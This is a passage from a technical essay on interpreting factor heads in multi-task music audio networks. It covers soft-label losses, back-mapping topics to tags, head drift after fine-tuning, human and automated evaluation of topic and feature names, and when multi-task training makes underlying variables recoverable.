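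Labels also limit what a block is likely to contain. On the instrument dataset, every single-source representation did worse than a standard set of timbre measurements, and none of the eight sources was specifically about instruments. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning of Audio Representations for Music Understanding*, McCallum, Korzeniowski and colleagues (2022) trained one network on about 1.8 million songs with a vocabulary of 500 expert labels and another on the songs without labels. The network trained with labels got excellent results on many tagging tasks, but it generalised less well than the other to tasks the labels did not cover.

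### What a predicted distribution means

Some excerpts sound so similar that the network gives them the same representation. The head must then give them the same prediction, even if their targets differ. If $\bar z$ is the average of their targets, their average loss is

$$\text{constant}-\sum_k \bar z_k\log\hat z_k,$$

and its gradient is $\hat z_k-\bar z_k$. This is zero when $\hat z=\bar z$, so the best prediction is the average factor distribution of the inputs that look alike to the network. In general notation, the ideal head outputs

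$$\hat z^*(x)=\mathbb E[\,z\mid h(x)\,].$$

A one-layer head may not be flexible enough to match every such average. But if training reaches the minimum, its errors at least cancel over the training set as a whole, because the gradient for each constant $b_k$ is the average of $\hat z_k-z_k$ over all songs. (The music study also applies a very small penalty to large weights, which disturbs this slightly.)

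The averaging result depends on the order of the two distributions in the loss. *Phrase Grounding by Soft-Label Chain Conditional Random Field* (2019) calls the target-first form "mean-seeking" and notes that the reversed form loses this property. *ULTRA* (2022), a system that estimates how much of a tissue sample is tumour, uses the reversed form. With that form, the best prediction for look-alike inputs is the normalised geometric mean of their targets. For two excerpts with targets (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the target-first loss leads to (0.7, 0.3) and the reversed loss to (0.75, 0.25). If either target is zero for a factor, the reversed loss forces the prediction for that factor to zero. The music study describes its loss only in words, but it used PyTorch, where the target-first form is standard. If it used that form, the averaging result applies.

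Because the prediction is an average, (0.5, 0.5) on soul and dance can mean at least two things. For example, a hundred excerpts might contain a similar drum break. If they all come from songs that are half soul and half dance, the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which describes each song correctly. If fifty come from pure soul songs and fifty from pure dance songs, the best prediction is still (0.5, 0.5), but only because the drum break isn't enough to tell which genre a song belongs to.

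The targets can also be ambiguous. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) builds target distributions for satellite images from the votes of ten experts, so an even split means the experts disagreed. With tags, a song can have a target of (0.5, 0.5) because it blends two styles or because listeners disagree about which one it is, and even a perfect prediction of the target would not show which.

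The heads in the music study predict each weight but not its square. Adding an output for the square could separate mixed songs from uncertain predictions. For the mixed songs, the average square is 0.25, which equals the square of the average weight. For the pure songs, the squares are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. Subtracting the squared average weight from the average square gives the variance of the targets among look-alike excerpts, which is 0 for the mixed songs and 0.25 for the pure ones.

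Predictions for a whole song also depend on how its excerpts are combined. Suppose the soul score is 4 higher than the dance score in one excerpt, and the two are equal in another. The head gives soul weights of 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. Averaging the two representations before applying the head gives a score difference of 2 and a soul weight of 0.88. Kim and colleagues average representations for their transfer tests but do not say how they combined excerpts when predicting factors for the plot.

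### From factors back to tags

Back-mapping puts the predicted weights into the pLSA formula in place of the original ones:

$$\hat p(w\mid x)=\sum_k p(w\mid k)\,\hat z_k(x).$$

Let topic 1 give "metal" a probability of 0.5 and "loud" 0.2, and let topic 2 give them 0.1 and 0.4. For a song with the prediction (0.6, 0.4),

$$\hat p(\text{metal})=0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.34,$$
$$\hat p(\text{loud})=0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.4=0.28.$$

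As in pLSA, each value is the probability that one randomly drawn tag is the tag in question, so 0.34 for "metal" does not mean a 34% chance that the song is metal. The value also depends on the vocabulary, since "metal" gets a lower number if many listeners write "heavy metal" instead. Adding the probabilities of synonyms partly corrects for this.

For their plot, Kim and colleagues used the simpler method of showing the strongest predicted topics. In the example, printing only topic 1 suggests that "metal" is two and a half times as probable as "loud" (0.5 against 0.2), when the full prediction puts the two fairly close together. Predictions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) would also get the same printed name. But moving from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) switches the first printed word from "metal" to "loud", while the probability of "metal" falls only from 0.304 to 0.296.

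The top tag of the strongest topic may not be the most probable tag. Suppose topic 1 gives "metal" 0.5 and "guitar" 0.4, and topic 2 gives "folk" 0.5 and "guitar" 0.4. For a prediction of (0.55, 0.45), the strongest topic is topic 1, whose top tag is "metal", but back-mapping gives "guitar" 0.40 and "metal" only 0.275. With 50 factors, the strongest may have a weight of only 0.1, so labelling the prediction with that factor alone would leave out 90% of the weight. *Deep Label Distribution Learning with Label Ambiguity* returns every label whose predicted weight exceeds a threshold. A plot could likewise show every topic above a threshold, along with its weight.

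Another advantage of back-mapping over printing topics is that ideal heads trained on different but equally good pairs of factors lead to the same tag predictions. In the earlier example, two pairs fitted the tags equally well, and a song with weight $a$ on factor $A$ had weight $a'=2a-0.5$ on factor $A'$. Averages obey the same equation, so if an ideal head trained on the first pair predicts 0.6 on $A$, one trained on the second predicts 0.7 on $A'$. Both give "soul" 0.48, "dance" 0.20 and "electronic" 0.32, although the topic names would differ.

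### Choosing which terms to print

A factor assigns a probability to every tag in the vocabulary, and a plot has room for about four. The obvious choice is the tags with the highest $p(w\mid k)$, but some tags are common everywhere. Dividing by a tag's share of the whole collection, $p(w)$, favours the distinctive ones instead. Suppose three tags have these values for a soul factor:

| Tag | Probability in the factor | Share of the collection | Ratio |
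|---|---|---|---|
| soul | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Favorite | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| Neo-Soul | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 |

Ranking the factor's labels by frequency gives "soul, Favorite, Neo-Soul", while ranking them by distinctiveness gives "Neo-Soul, soul, Favorite". The factor and the songs are the same, but the first list makes the factor look partly about approval, and the second makes it look like a style of the 1990s.

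The ratio alone is also risky because it rewards rare tags. A misspelling that occurs only once in the collection belongs almost entirely to one factor, so its ratio will be close to the maximum. A compromise is to rank the tags by

$$\lambda\log p(w\mid k)+(1-\lambda)\log\frac{p(w\mid k)}{p(w)},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0.5$, the order becomes "soul, Neo-Soul, Favorite". The music study prints the "strongest" tags of each topic without giving its ranking rule.

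Back-mapped predictions can also rank a tag highly just because it is common. If "rock" is the most common tag in the collection, it may be the top prediction for most songs, including many that are not especially rock. Comparing the predicted probability $\hat p(w\mid x)$ with the tag's overall probability $p(w)$ shows which tags are unusually probable for song $x$.

### Years and tempos

A release-year head predicts weights on bell curves, and the simplest way to turn them back into a year is to average the centres:

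$$\hat v=\sum_k \hat z_k\,\mu_k.$$

With curves centred on 1974 and 1982 and weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the weighted average of the centres gives 1976.2 for the 1976 single. This average cannot fall outside the range of the centres, so a song from 1970, with a weight of 0.98 on the earlier curve, comes out at 1974.1 even if the head predicts its target perfectly. Using fifty curves reduces the error where their centres are close together, but the estimates for the earliest and latest songs can still be too close to the middle of the range.

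A single number also hides a split prediction. If half of the recordings that sound like a certain funk record date from 1976 and half are imitations from 2015, the average is in the mid-1990s, when none of them were recorded. The problem is worse for tempo. Some values in the tempo data are halved, so songs that run at 120 beats per minute may have targets near 60 or near 120. The head learns to predict both, and the average is 90, which is wrong for all of these songs.

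The predicted curves show this if researchers plot them in full,

$$\hat p(v\mid x)=\sum_k\hat z_k\,\mathcal N(v;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),$$

because the plot then has two peaks. ULTRA handles the mismatch between a distribution and the number it stands for by adding a separate output that predicts the number directly. That output minimises the squared error, whose best prediction is again an average, so it would not rescue the 60-or-120 case.

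### Using the heads on unfamiliar recordings

A softmax head has no output for "none of these", so even a recording of a lawnmower gets 50 weights that sum to one, and a plot would show the strongest topic's terms beside it. The same problem arises, less severely, with a style of music that hardly occurs in the training data. For their plot, Kim and colleagues predicted the factors from recordings in GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 clips in ten genres. Some of its tracks may also be in the training data.

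A flat distribution might be a warning that the input is unfamiliar, since unfamiliar inputs tend to produce higher entropy in ordinary classifiers. The entropy, $-\sum_k\hat z_k\log\hat z_k$, ranges from 0 when one factor has all the weight to about 3.9 when all 50 have equal weight. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, connect the higher entropy to the geometry of the representation, in that unfamiliar inputs have on average no component along the directions that separate the known classes, so the head has little information for choosing between those classes.

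Their proof covers classifiers trained until all examples of a class have nearly the same representation. Networks trained on mixed targets may not reach that state. High entropy is also normal for a song that mixes many styles, so an entropy threshold would discard some good predictions along with the bad ones.

### What happens to the heads after fine-tuning

A music service may fine-tune the network for its own recommendations. Fine-tuning continues the training on the new task, which changes the shared layers from $h$ to some $h'$. The old tag head now receives $h'(x)$, but its weights were fitted to $h(x)$. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, the first measuring soul and the second dance, and fine-tuning swaps them. The new task's head adapts to the swap, but the old tag head still uses the first number to predict soul. It therefore predicts dance for every soul song,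 even though the representation still separates the two perfectly.

*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) notes that heads "can quickly become disconnected from the representation" in this way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote to their plot, saying that the network's original heads can no longer supply the explanations after fine-tuning.

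In experiments on images, an old output head can lose much more accuracy than a refitted one. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), a network learned to classify five kinds of image and then five others. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 85% to 63%, but a linear probe refitted to the new representation lost only 5.7%. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a more extreme drop in accuracy on the first task, from 0.548 to zero. A new linear head on the frozen network restored it to 0.415, so most of the information had survived even though the old head could no longer decode it.

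Refitting a head requires the original labels. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, instead fit a linear translation from the new representation to the old one by minimising

$$\|W h'(x)+b-h(x)\|^2.$$

Translating the new representation back into the old one requires only the inputs and both versions of the network. Filus and colleagues split the old representation into many small features and counted how many seemed to disappear after further training. The translation recovered many of them, though recovery tended to weaken as the network learned more tasks. In the music case, the old tag head could read the translated vector and keep its topic names if the translation is accurate enough.

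Fine-tuning is not always this damaging. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) fitted probes for true and false statements on a language model, Mistral 7B, and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. On statements about cities, the old probe reached 95.8% accuracy and a newly fitted one 95.9%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports successful transfer even where the relevant direction had moved. But these probes make yes-or-no decisions, which can stay the same after a moderate shift. A topic head must estimate the proportions of 50 factors accurately, and raising one score by 1 multiplies that factor's odds by 2.7.

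### Fine-tuning together with the original sources

Kim and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they present as a hypothesis and did not test. Fine-tuning could continue to train on the original sources alongside the new task, with a combined loss such as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\sum_t\mathcal L_t,$$

where $\mathcal L_t$ is the loss of original source $t$. Each time the representation changed, the old heads would then change with it.

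In the closest later test, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten tasks in sequence and mixed in a varying share of the earlier examples, a technique called replay. A small share kept the old classes linearly separable in the representation, but the old output layer matched a refitted probe only when nearly all the old data were included. Their explanation is that a few stored examples end up tightly clustered, so many settings of the output layer classify them correctly, but most of those settings misclassify the examples that were not stored.

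The gap was much smaller when each task had its own head, as in the music networks. The results therefore support the proposal for a service that keeps all its training data, but are less encouraging for one that keeps a small sample. Each image had only one correct class, so the results do not show how well a head would preserve the proportions in a factor distribution. Access to the data may be the bigger obstacle. Kim (2021), in *Increasing trust in complex machine learning systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the music study, observes that people who reuse a network rarely control how it was trained.

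Even when fine-tuning includes the original data, the old heads may miss what the model newly learns. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), a model that had learned several tasks about real cities was fine-tuned on invented cities, with the original data mixed in. When it was fine-tuned on certain tasks, what it learned about the new cities did not carry over to the other tasks, apparently because training had stored it in parts of the representation that those other tasks do not use. A music network could likewise keep an accurate tag head but store what it learns about a service's listeners where that head cannot read it. The printed topic terms would then be correct but omit what fine-tuning added.

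Kim, Urbano and colleagues released 384 trained networks in *MTL Music Representation, data underlying the publication*, which makes a direct test on music feasible. Researchers could fine-tune one of these networks with and without the original sources and compare the old heads' losses on songs outside the training set.

Other methods restrict how much the representation can change. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti and Gal, 2023) penalizes moving the internal features away from their original values. Across ten fine-tuning tasks, this greatly reduced the loss of concepts unrelated to the new task. The penalty does not need the original labels, but it limits how much the network can adapt.

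Freezing the old heads is not enough to keep their outputs unchanged. Aburaddaha, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found this in *SceneMiner*, using a network that tags driving scenes and scores their risk. They replaced the part that predicts motion, whose output also feeds the representation that the other heads use. The weights of the tag and risk heads stayed the same, but one measure of tagging accuracy fell by about a third, and the correlation between the risk scores and their targets changed sign. They avoided this by also freezing everything that feeds the shared representation and starting the new parts at zero, which kept the tag and risk results unchanged to within 0.0001. The equivalent for the music network is to freeze it up to the feature layer and train only a new head. The topic predictions then stay exactly as they were, but the new head has to use a representation built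 for the old tasks.

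## Testing whether the topic terms are good names

Keeping the heads accurate preserves the predicted weights, but the terms that name each factor could still be wrong. Researchers can test a factor's name in two ways. People who know the terms should agree that they belong together, and songs with high weights for the factor should fit the terms better than songs with low weights. A name can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the terms for the metal factor clearly belong together, but the head may give that factor a high weight for any song with distorted guitars.

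### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test for each part. In word intrusion, the researcher takes a topic's five most probable terms and adds a sixth, the intruder. The intruder has a low probability in this topic, so it is unlikely to share the topic's meaning. It also has a high probability in some other topic, so raters won't pick it just because it is rare. Raters see the six terms in random order and pick the one they think does not belong. The topic's score, called model precision, is the share of raters who pick the intruder.

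Suppose a made-up topic has the top terms "soul, funk, Motown, groove, rnb" and the intruder is "black metal". If seven of eight raters pick "black metal", the score is 0.875. A second topic has the top terms "happy, catchy, fun, Favorite, summer" and the intruder "acoustic". Two raters pick "acoustic", five pick "Favorite" and one picks "summer", so the score is 0.25, not much better than the 0.17 expected from guessing. The wrong answers also show which term doesn't fit. In one topic from the *New York Times*, seven of eight raters picked "taxis" from a list that included "committee", "legislation" and "republican", although it was one of the topic's own top terms.

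Topic intrusion tests the weights. Raters see the title and first few sentences of a document, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable terms. Three are the topics with the highest weights in that document, and the fourth is a random low-weight topic. Raters again pick the one that does not belong. If $\theta_*$ is the weight of the true intruder and $\theta_s$ the weight of the topic that rater $s$ picked, the score for $S$ raters is

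$$\text{topic log odds}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log\theta_*-\log\theta_s\right).$$

The best possible score is zero, which means that every rater found the intruder. Suppose the 1976 single has weights of 0.70 on soul-and-funk, 0.20 on dance-pop and 0.05 on a cheerful factor, and the intruder is a metal factor with a weight of 0.001. If six of eight raters pick metal and two pick the cheerful factor, the score is $2\times\log(0.001/0.05)/8=-0.98$. If those two raters had picked soul-and-funk instead, the score would be −1.64, a larger penalty because the model gave that factor more weight.

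In a music version, raters would need to hear the song, since they can tell little from its title. The task tests how well the factors summarise the tags if it uses the original pLSA weights, and also tests how well the head predicts those weights from audio if it uses the predicted ones.

### Better fit with less readable topics

Chang and colleagues used both tasks to compare pLSA, LDA and the correlated topic model, a variant of LDA in which some topics tend to occur together. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task. The researchers removed proper nouns because these had made early trials too dependent on general knowledge.

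The correlated model usually predicted unseen documents best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log probability per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSA. But it generally did worst on both rater tasks. Across models, higher predictive scores tended to go with lower model precision, and pLSA's topics became less readable as their number grew. Choosing the number of music factors by fit alone could therefore make the names worse.

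The test itself may explain part of the correlated model's poor result. Chang and colleagues point out that the intruder may come from a closely related topic, which makes it hard to spot. Music tags have the same problem. For example, "disco" would be a difficult intruder in a list of soul terms, even if the list were excellent.

### Coherence scores and what they miss

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most researchers score topics automatically. The most common score, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two terms occur together than they would if they were independent:

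$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(w_i,w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}}{-\log p(w_i,w_j)}.$$

It is 0 for independent terms and 1 for terms that only ever occur together. A topic's coherence is the sum or average over all pairs of its top terms. In a made-up collection of 1,000 songs, three pairs of tags might give these values:

| Pair of tags | Songs with the first | Songs with the second | Songs with both | NPMI |
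|---|---|---|---|---|
| soul, funk | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| happy, Favorite | 100 | 200 | 30 | 0.12 |
| shelf-3, ripped-2008 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

The tags in the first pair occur together five times as often as independence predicts, so their score is $\log 5/(-\log 0.04)=0.50$. The last pair gets a perfect score, although its tags are just one listener's private labels. Using coherence to check pLSA is also somewhat circular, because pLSA finds its factors from the same co-occurrences.

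Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The researchers then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 raters per topic because they calculated that eight were too few to detect typical differences between models. One neural model scored clearly best on NPMI, an automatic measure of coherence. With human raters, that model did better at word intrusion, but LDA did better when people rated how related the terms were. Across different texts and ways of counting, the correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. When the researchers simulated comparisons between models, even the best automatic scores showed differences that people did not see about a fifth of the time.

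Some individual topics show why:

| Some of the top terms | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Raters who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, year, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

The first list consists of abbreviations that often occur together in company reports but mean little to most people. The second makes sense to anyone who recognises the vocabulary of property listings, so a low human score does not always mean a bad topic. Raters of music factors would similarly need to know what "Neo-Soul" and "doom metal" mean, or at least be able to say that they don't.

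### Applying the name to new examples

All these scores are based mainly on lists of words, but people also apply topics to documents. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built around that use. A rater reads 15 of a topic's top terms and seven documents with high weights for the topic, then names the category. The rater then sees seven other documents, spread across the range of weights, scores each from 1 to 5 on how well it fits that name, and ranks them from most to least representative.

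The result is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that the rater and the model put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Seven songs make 21 pairs. If a rater agrees with a factor's weights on 18 pairs and disagrees on three, $\tau$ is (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71.

The study covered three topic models and two collections, with eight topics for each combination. LDA did at least as well as the two newer models. NPMI was nearly useless for predicting which topics would do well with raters, because its correlations with the human results were between −0.18 and 0.01.

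Comparing raters with one another can also help show whether the topic or the model's weights are at fault. Hoyle and colleagues found that topics on which raters disagreed tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. Where raters agreed with one another but not with the model, the weights were more likely to be at fault. If listeners agree about which songs are soul but the predicted soul weights rank the songs differently, changing the topic terms will not help.

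The researchers also gave the tasks to language models and estimated the probability that each would do at least as well as a randomly chosen human rater. For scoring individual documents, this was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles and 0.65 on summaries of US bills, but only 0.22 and 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B. The better models can therefore replace one rater but not a group, whose disagreements are among the best signs of a bad topic. Ranking whole topics was harder. On Wikipedia, the best language model's ranking correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, while a single person's ranking correlated at 0.41 with that of the other raters. A language model that reads only a clip's tags also cannot judge whether the clip sounds like soul.

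### Names that language models write

Some factors, such as the timbre groups of artists, have no topic terms. Researchers who study language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The set can contain millions of features, too many for people to name. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source system in which one language model writes the names and another helps to score them.

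The usual procedure is to show a language model passages in which the feature is strongly active and ask for a short description. A second language model then uses only that description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. In simulation scoring, it predicts a value for every token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the correlation with the true values. For example, if the true activity on four tokens is 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 and the prediction is 1, 1, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.90. In fuzzing, which takes less compute, the second model judges whether marked tokens in a passage match the description.

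Free-text names can be vague or inconsistent. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a structured language whose descriptions are equally accurate, but shorter and more consistent. Testing several possible names against each other can also improve them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent writes prompts to separate competing explanations, which leads to better names than a single attempt. For the soul factor, a comparable test would play the network soul music without heavy bass, then heavy-bass music from other genres.

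Testing a name only on strongly active examples favours names that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for the dogs and the cat. "Animal" fits all three active pictures, so it looks as good as "pet". The solution is to include the inactive pictures. The score is then the number of pictures that activate the unit and fit the name, divided by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing or adding concept labels, which should lower the score. Only five passed, including correlation and the overlap measure in this example. On a music plot, "popular music" might fit every clip with a high soul weight, and only the other clips would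 show that the name is too broad.

A factor can also be interpretable without a name. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion by showing raters four passages in which a feature is active and one in which it is not. On 56 features, the human raters (the researchers themselves) found the odd one out 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They reached 78% with the most strongly active passages. Their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. This task would work well for a timbre group, since listeners can pick out the odd clip without naming what the other four share.

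### Good scores on untrained networks

A name can predict a feature's activity well even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to language models of different sizes and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then named 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the names, mainly by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger networks.

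The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell almost to chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it occurred. The main result may occur because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If each word always enters as the same vector, some features will be active for one particular word, and such features are easy to name. Consistent with this, the random networks' features were concentrated on fewer distinct tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract content, but the name scores did not reflect this difference.

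Heap and colleagues' result means that a high name score is not evidence that training produced the feature or that the network computes anything interesting with it. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. An untrained music network would probably also have some numbers that "heavy bass" describes well, because the spectrogram already separates low sounds from high ones. Researchers should therefore report name scores for an untrained network alongside those for the trained one.

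A scorer may be able to do well without the name. Public data for fuzzing often consist of short passages centred on the token where the feature is most active. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a rule that answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for language models given the names. The stored data did not include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. There was little sign that the language models had used this shortcut, but the result shows that 0.838 is not an impressive score on such data. A better test cuts passages at random positions and checks whether the score falls when the names are shuffled among features. With one commercial scoring model, it fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so that model's score clearly depended on the names.

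### Names that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe a neuron whose meaning seemed obvious in one dataset but different in others, even though the network was the same. Neuron 221 is one of the 768 numbers in the language model BERT's final representation of a sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were mostly historical statements that began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

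To find out how common this was, the researchers collected the ten highest-scoring sentences for various neurons and for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of the neurons. They also drew random groups of ten sentences. Two people looked for a shared pattern in each group without knowing how the sentences were chosen.

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups examined | Both people found a pattern |
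|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction was as easy to interpret as a neuron. Across the four datasets, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the representation, in which similar sentences lie close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often come from one small cluster and resemble each other, but in another dataset a different cluster lies furthest along that direction. Some meanings did carry over, since certain words became steadily more or less common in all four datasets as the same neuron's activation rose.

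The raters also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported an average of 0.56 patterns per group and another 1.6, so the results of a study with a single rater may partly reflect how readily that person sees patterns.

Changing the examples can affect scores even within one dataset. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored feature names on repeated draws of examples from the same collection of text. The average scores stayed fairly stable, but under three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from different draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. A plot showing only the best-named factors from a single draw would therefore be misleading.

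### A protocol for naming music factors

1. **Choose clips from the whole range.** For each factor, researchers select clips with high, middling and near-zero predicted weights. A name that works only for the highest weights would mislabel many songs on a plot. None of these clips should have helped to produce the name.

2. **Ask for names without showing the terms.** Listeners who know the styles but have not seen the model, the weights or the topic terms hear several high-weight clips and write down what they share. They may answer "no clear name". Some groups should consist of random clips, to show how often listeners find a pattern where there is none.

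3. **Test the printed terms on other clips.** A second group of listeners scores how well new clips fit the terms, still without seeing the weights. Some of them receive the terms of another factor by mistake, as far as they know. If $\tau$ is 0.6 with the right terms and 0.1 with the wrong ones, the name is informative. If it is 0.6 and 0.5, the name adds little.

4. **Repeat with new clips and a second collection.** The second collection should have a different mix of styles. If the soul factor's highest-weight clips turn out to be slow jazz there, "soul" describes the first collection better than it describes the factor.

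5. **Leave some factors unnamed.** If listeners disagree, or the name fails in the second collection, the plot should show a number such as "factor 17" instead of the topic terms. The factor may still be useful for prediction. It might also have a clear meaning that the listeners can hear but cannot put into words, which the odd-one-out test with clips could reveal.

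## When training on several tasks makes the underlying factors recoverable

Listeners can confirm that a factor's name fits, but not how the network stores the factor. The network may represent soul as a single direction, or it may mix soul with tempo and era so that a rule for finding soul among old songs fails on new ones. There is good evidence that training on several tasks favours the single direction. Most of this evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know the true factors, and the result holds under fairly precise conditions.

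The "factors" in this research are variables that generate the input, such as the size and position of an object in a picture. The pLSA factors summarise labels, so they match such variables only to the extent that listeners' tags vary with those variables.

### Two heads and two unknowns

Suppose two underlying variables describe a song, $x_1$ for how soulful it is and $x_2$ for how danceable it is. One output head computes $x_1$ and another computes $x_1+x_2$. If their outputs are 0.2 and 0.5, then $x_2$ must be 0.3. No head outputs $x_2$, but the representation must contain it, because the heads compute their outputs from the representation alone. If the second head computes $2x_1$ instead, its output is 0.4 and $x_2$ could be anything.

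With one row per head, the two cases are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has rank 2, so the equations have one solution. The second has rank 1, and adding a hundred more heads that output multiples of $x_1$ would not raise its rank. For $D$ variables, the tasks have to span all $D$ dimensions, which takes at least $D$ tasks, and more if some are redundant.

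In practice, task heads seldom output exact values. Many output only a yes-or-no label, and it is less obvious that a few such labels could determine the underlying variables.

### Five scrambled variables

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, tested this with five random numbers as the underlying variables. One network scrambled the five numbers into activations that spanned nearly 200 dimensions, with only about 4% of the units active at a time. The scrambling kept all the information but destroyed its simple layout. A second network learned several yes-or-no tasks from these activations. Each task was to decide which side of a random flat boundary in the original five-dimensional space a point was on. Johnston and Fusi then examined the second network's layer just before the outputs, which corresponds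 to $h(x)$ in the music network.

They used two tests, each of which fits a simple linear decoder on one half of the space of variables and tests it on the other half. In the classification test, the decoder learns a yes-or-no task that the network never trained on. In the regression test, it learns to predict the value of one variable, and the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation that it predicts. A musical equivalent would be learning to tell soul from other music using only slow songs, then applying the same rule to fast ones. The rule still works if soul and tempo have separate, straight directions. On the scrambled input, decoders did well on the half they learned from and failed on the other.

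The regression test is stricter, because a slightly bent layout can still put most points on the correct side of a boundary. It also requires information that the training labels didn't give directly, since they recorded only which side a point was on and not how far away it was.

With one task, the representation collapsed onto a line, and the network discarded most of the information it didn't need for that task. With two tasks, the representation was mostly a plane. Once there were more tasks than variables, both scores approached their maximum. The classification score passed 90% with eight tasks, and $r^2$ passed 0.8 with nine. With ten tasks, a decoder could learn a new task from a few examples almost as well as if it had received the five variables themselves.

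The untested half of the space was new only to the decoder. The network was trained on examples from the whole space, so the result shows that one layout holds throughout that space. It does not show that the network could handle a kind of music missing from its training data.

The explanation is that related tasks can share their work. Fifteen yes-or-no answers about five variables vary in only about five independent ways, so training strengthens a component of the representation with about five dimensions, and all fifteen heads can use it. Johnston and Fusi also tried less convenient tasks:

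| Training tasks | Tasks needed for 90% correct | Tasks needed for $r^2$ of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only part of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example has a label for only one task | 11 | 14 |

The last row is closest to the music study, where each training step uses the labels of one source. That schedule seems to increase the number of tasks needed without preventing recovery.

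Johnston and Fusi also created tasks by dividing the space into a grid and giving each cell a random answer, so that one task's answers were almost no help in predicting another's. The variables were not recoverable from a network trained only on these grid tasks, but they were still clearly recoverable when training combined 15 ordinary tasks with 45 grid tasks. The factors in a music network might therefore remain recoverable even if many of its tags are arbitrary, as long as enough of the others follow a common structure.

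The method also worked on pictures of simple shapes and of chairs, after an image-recognition network had processed them. The classification scores were high and the regression scores moderately high. For chairs that the network had not trained on, only the classification test succeeded.

### Why accurate probabilities contain distances

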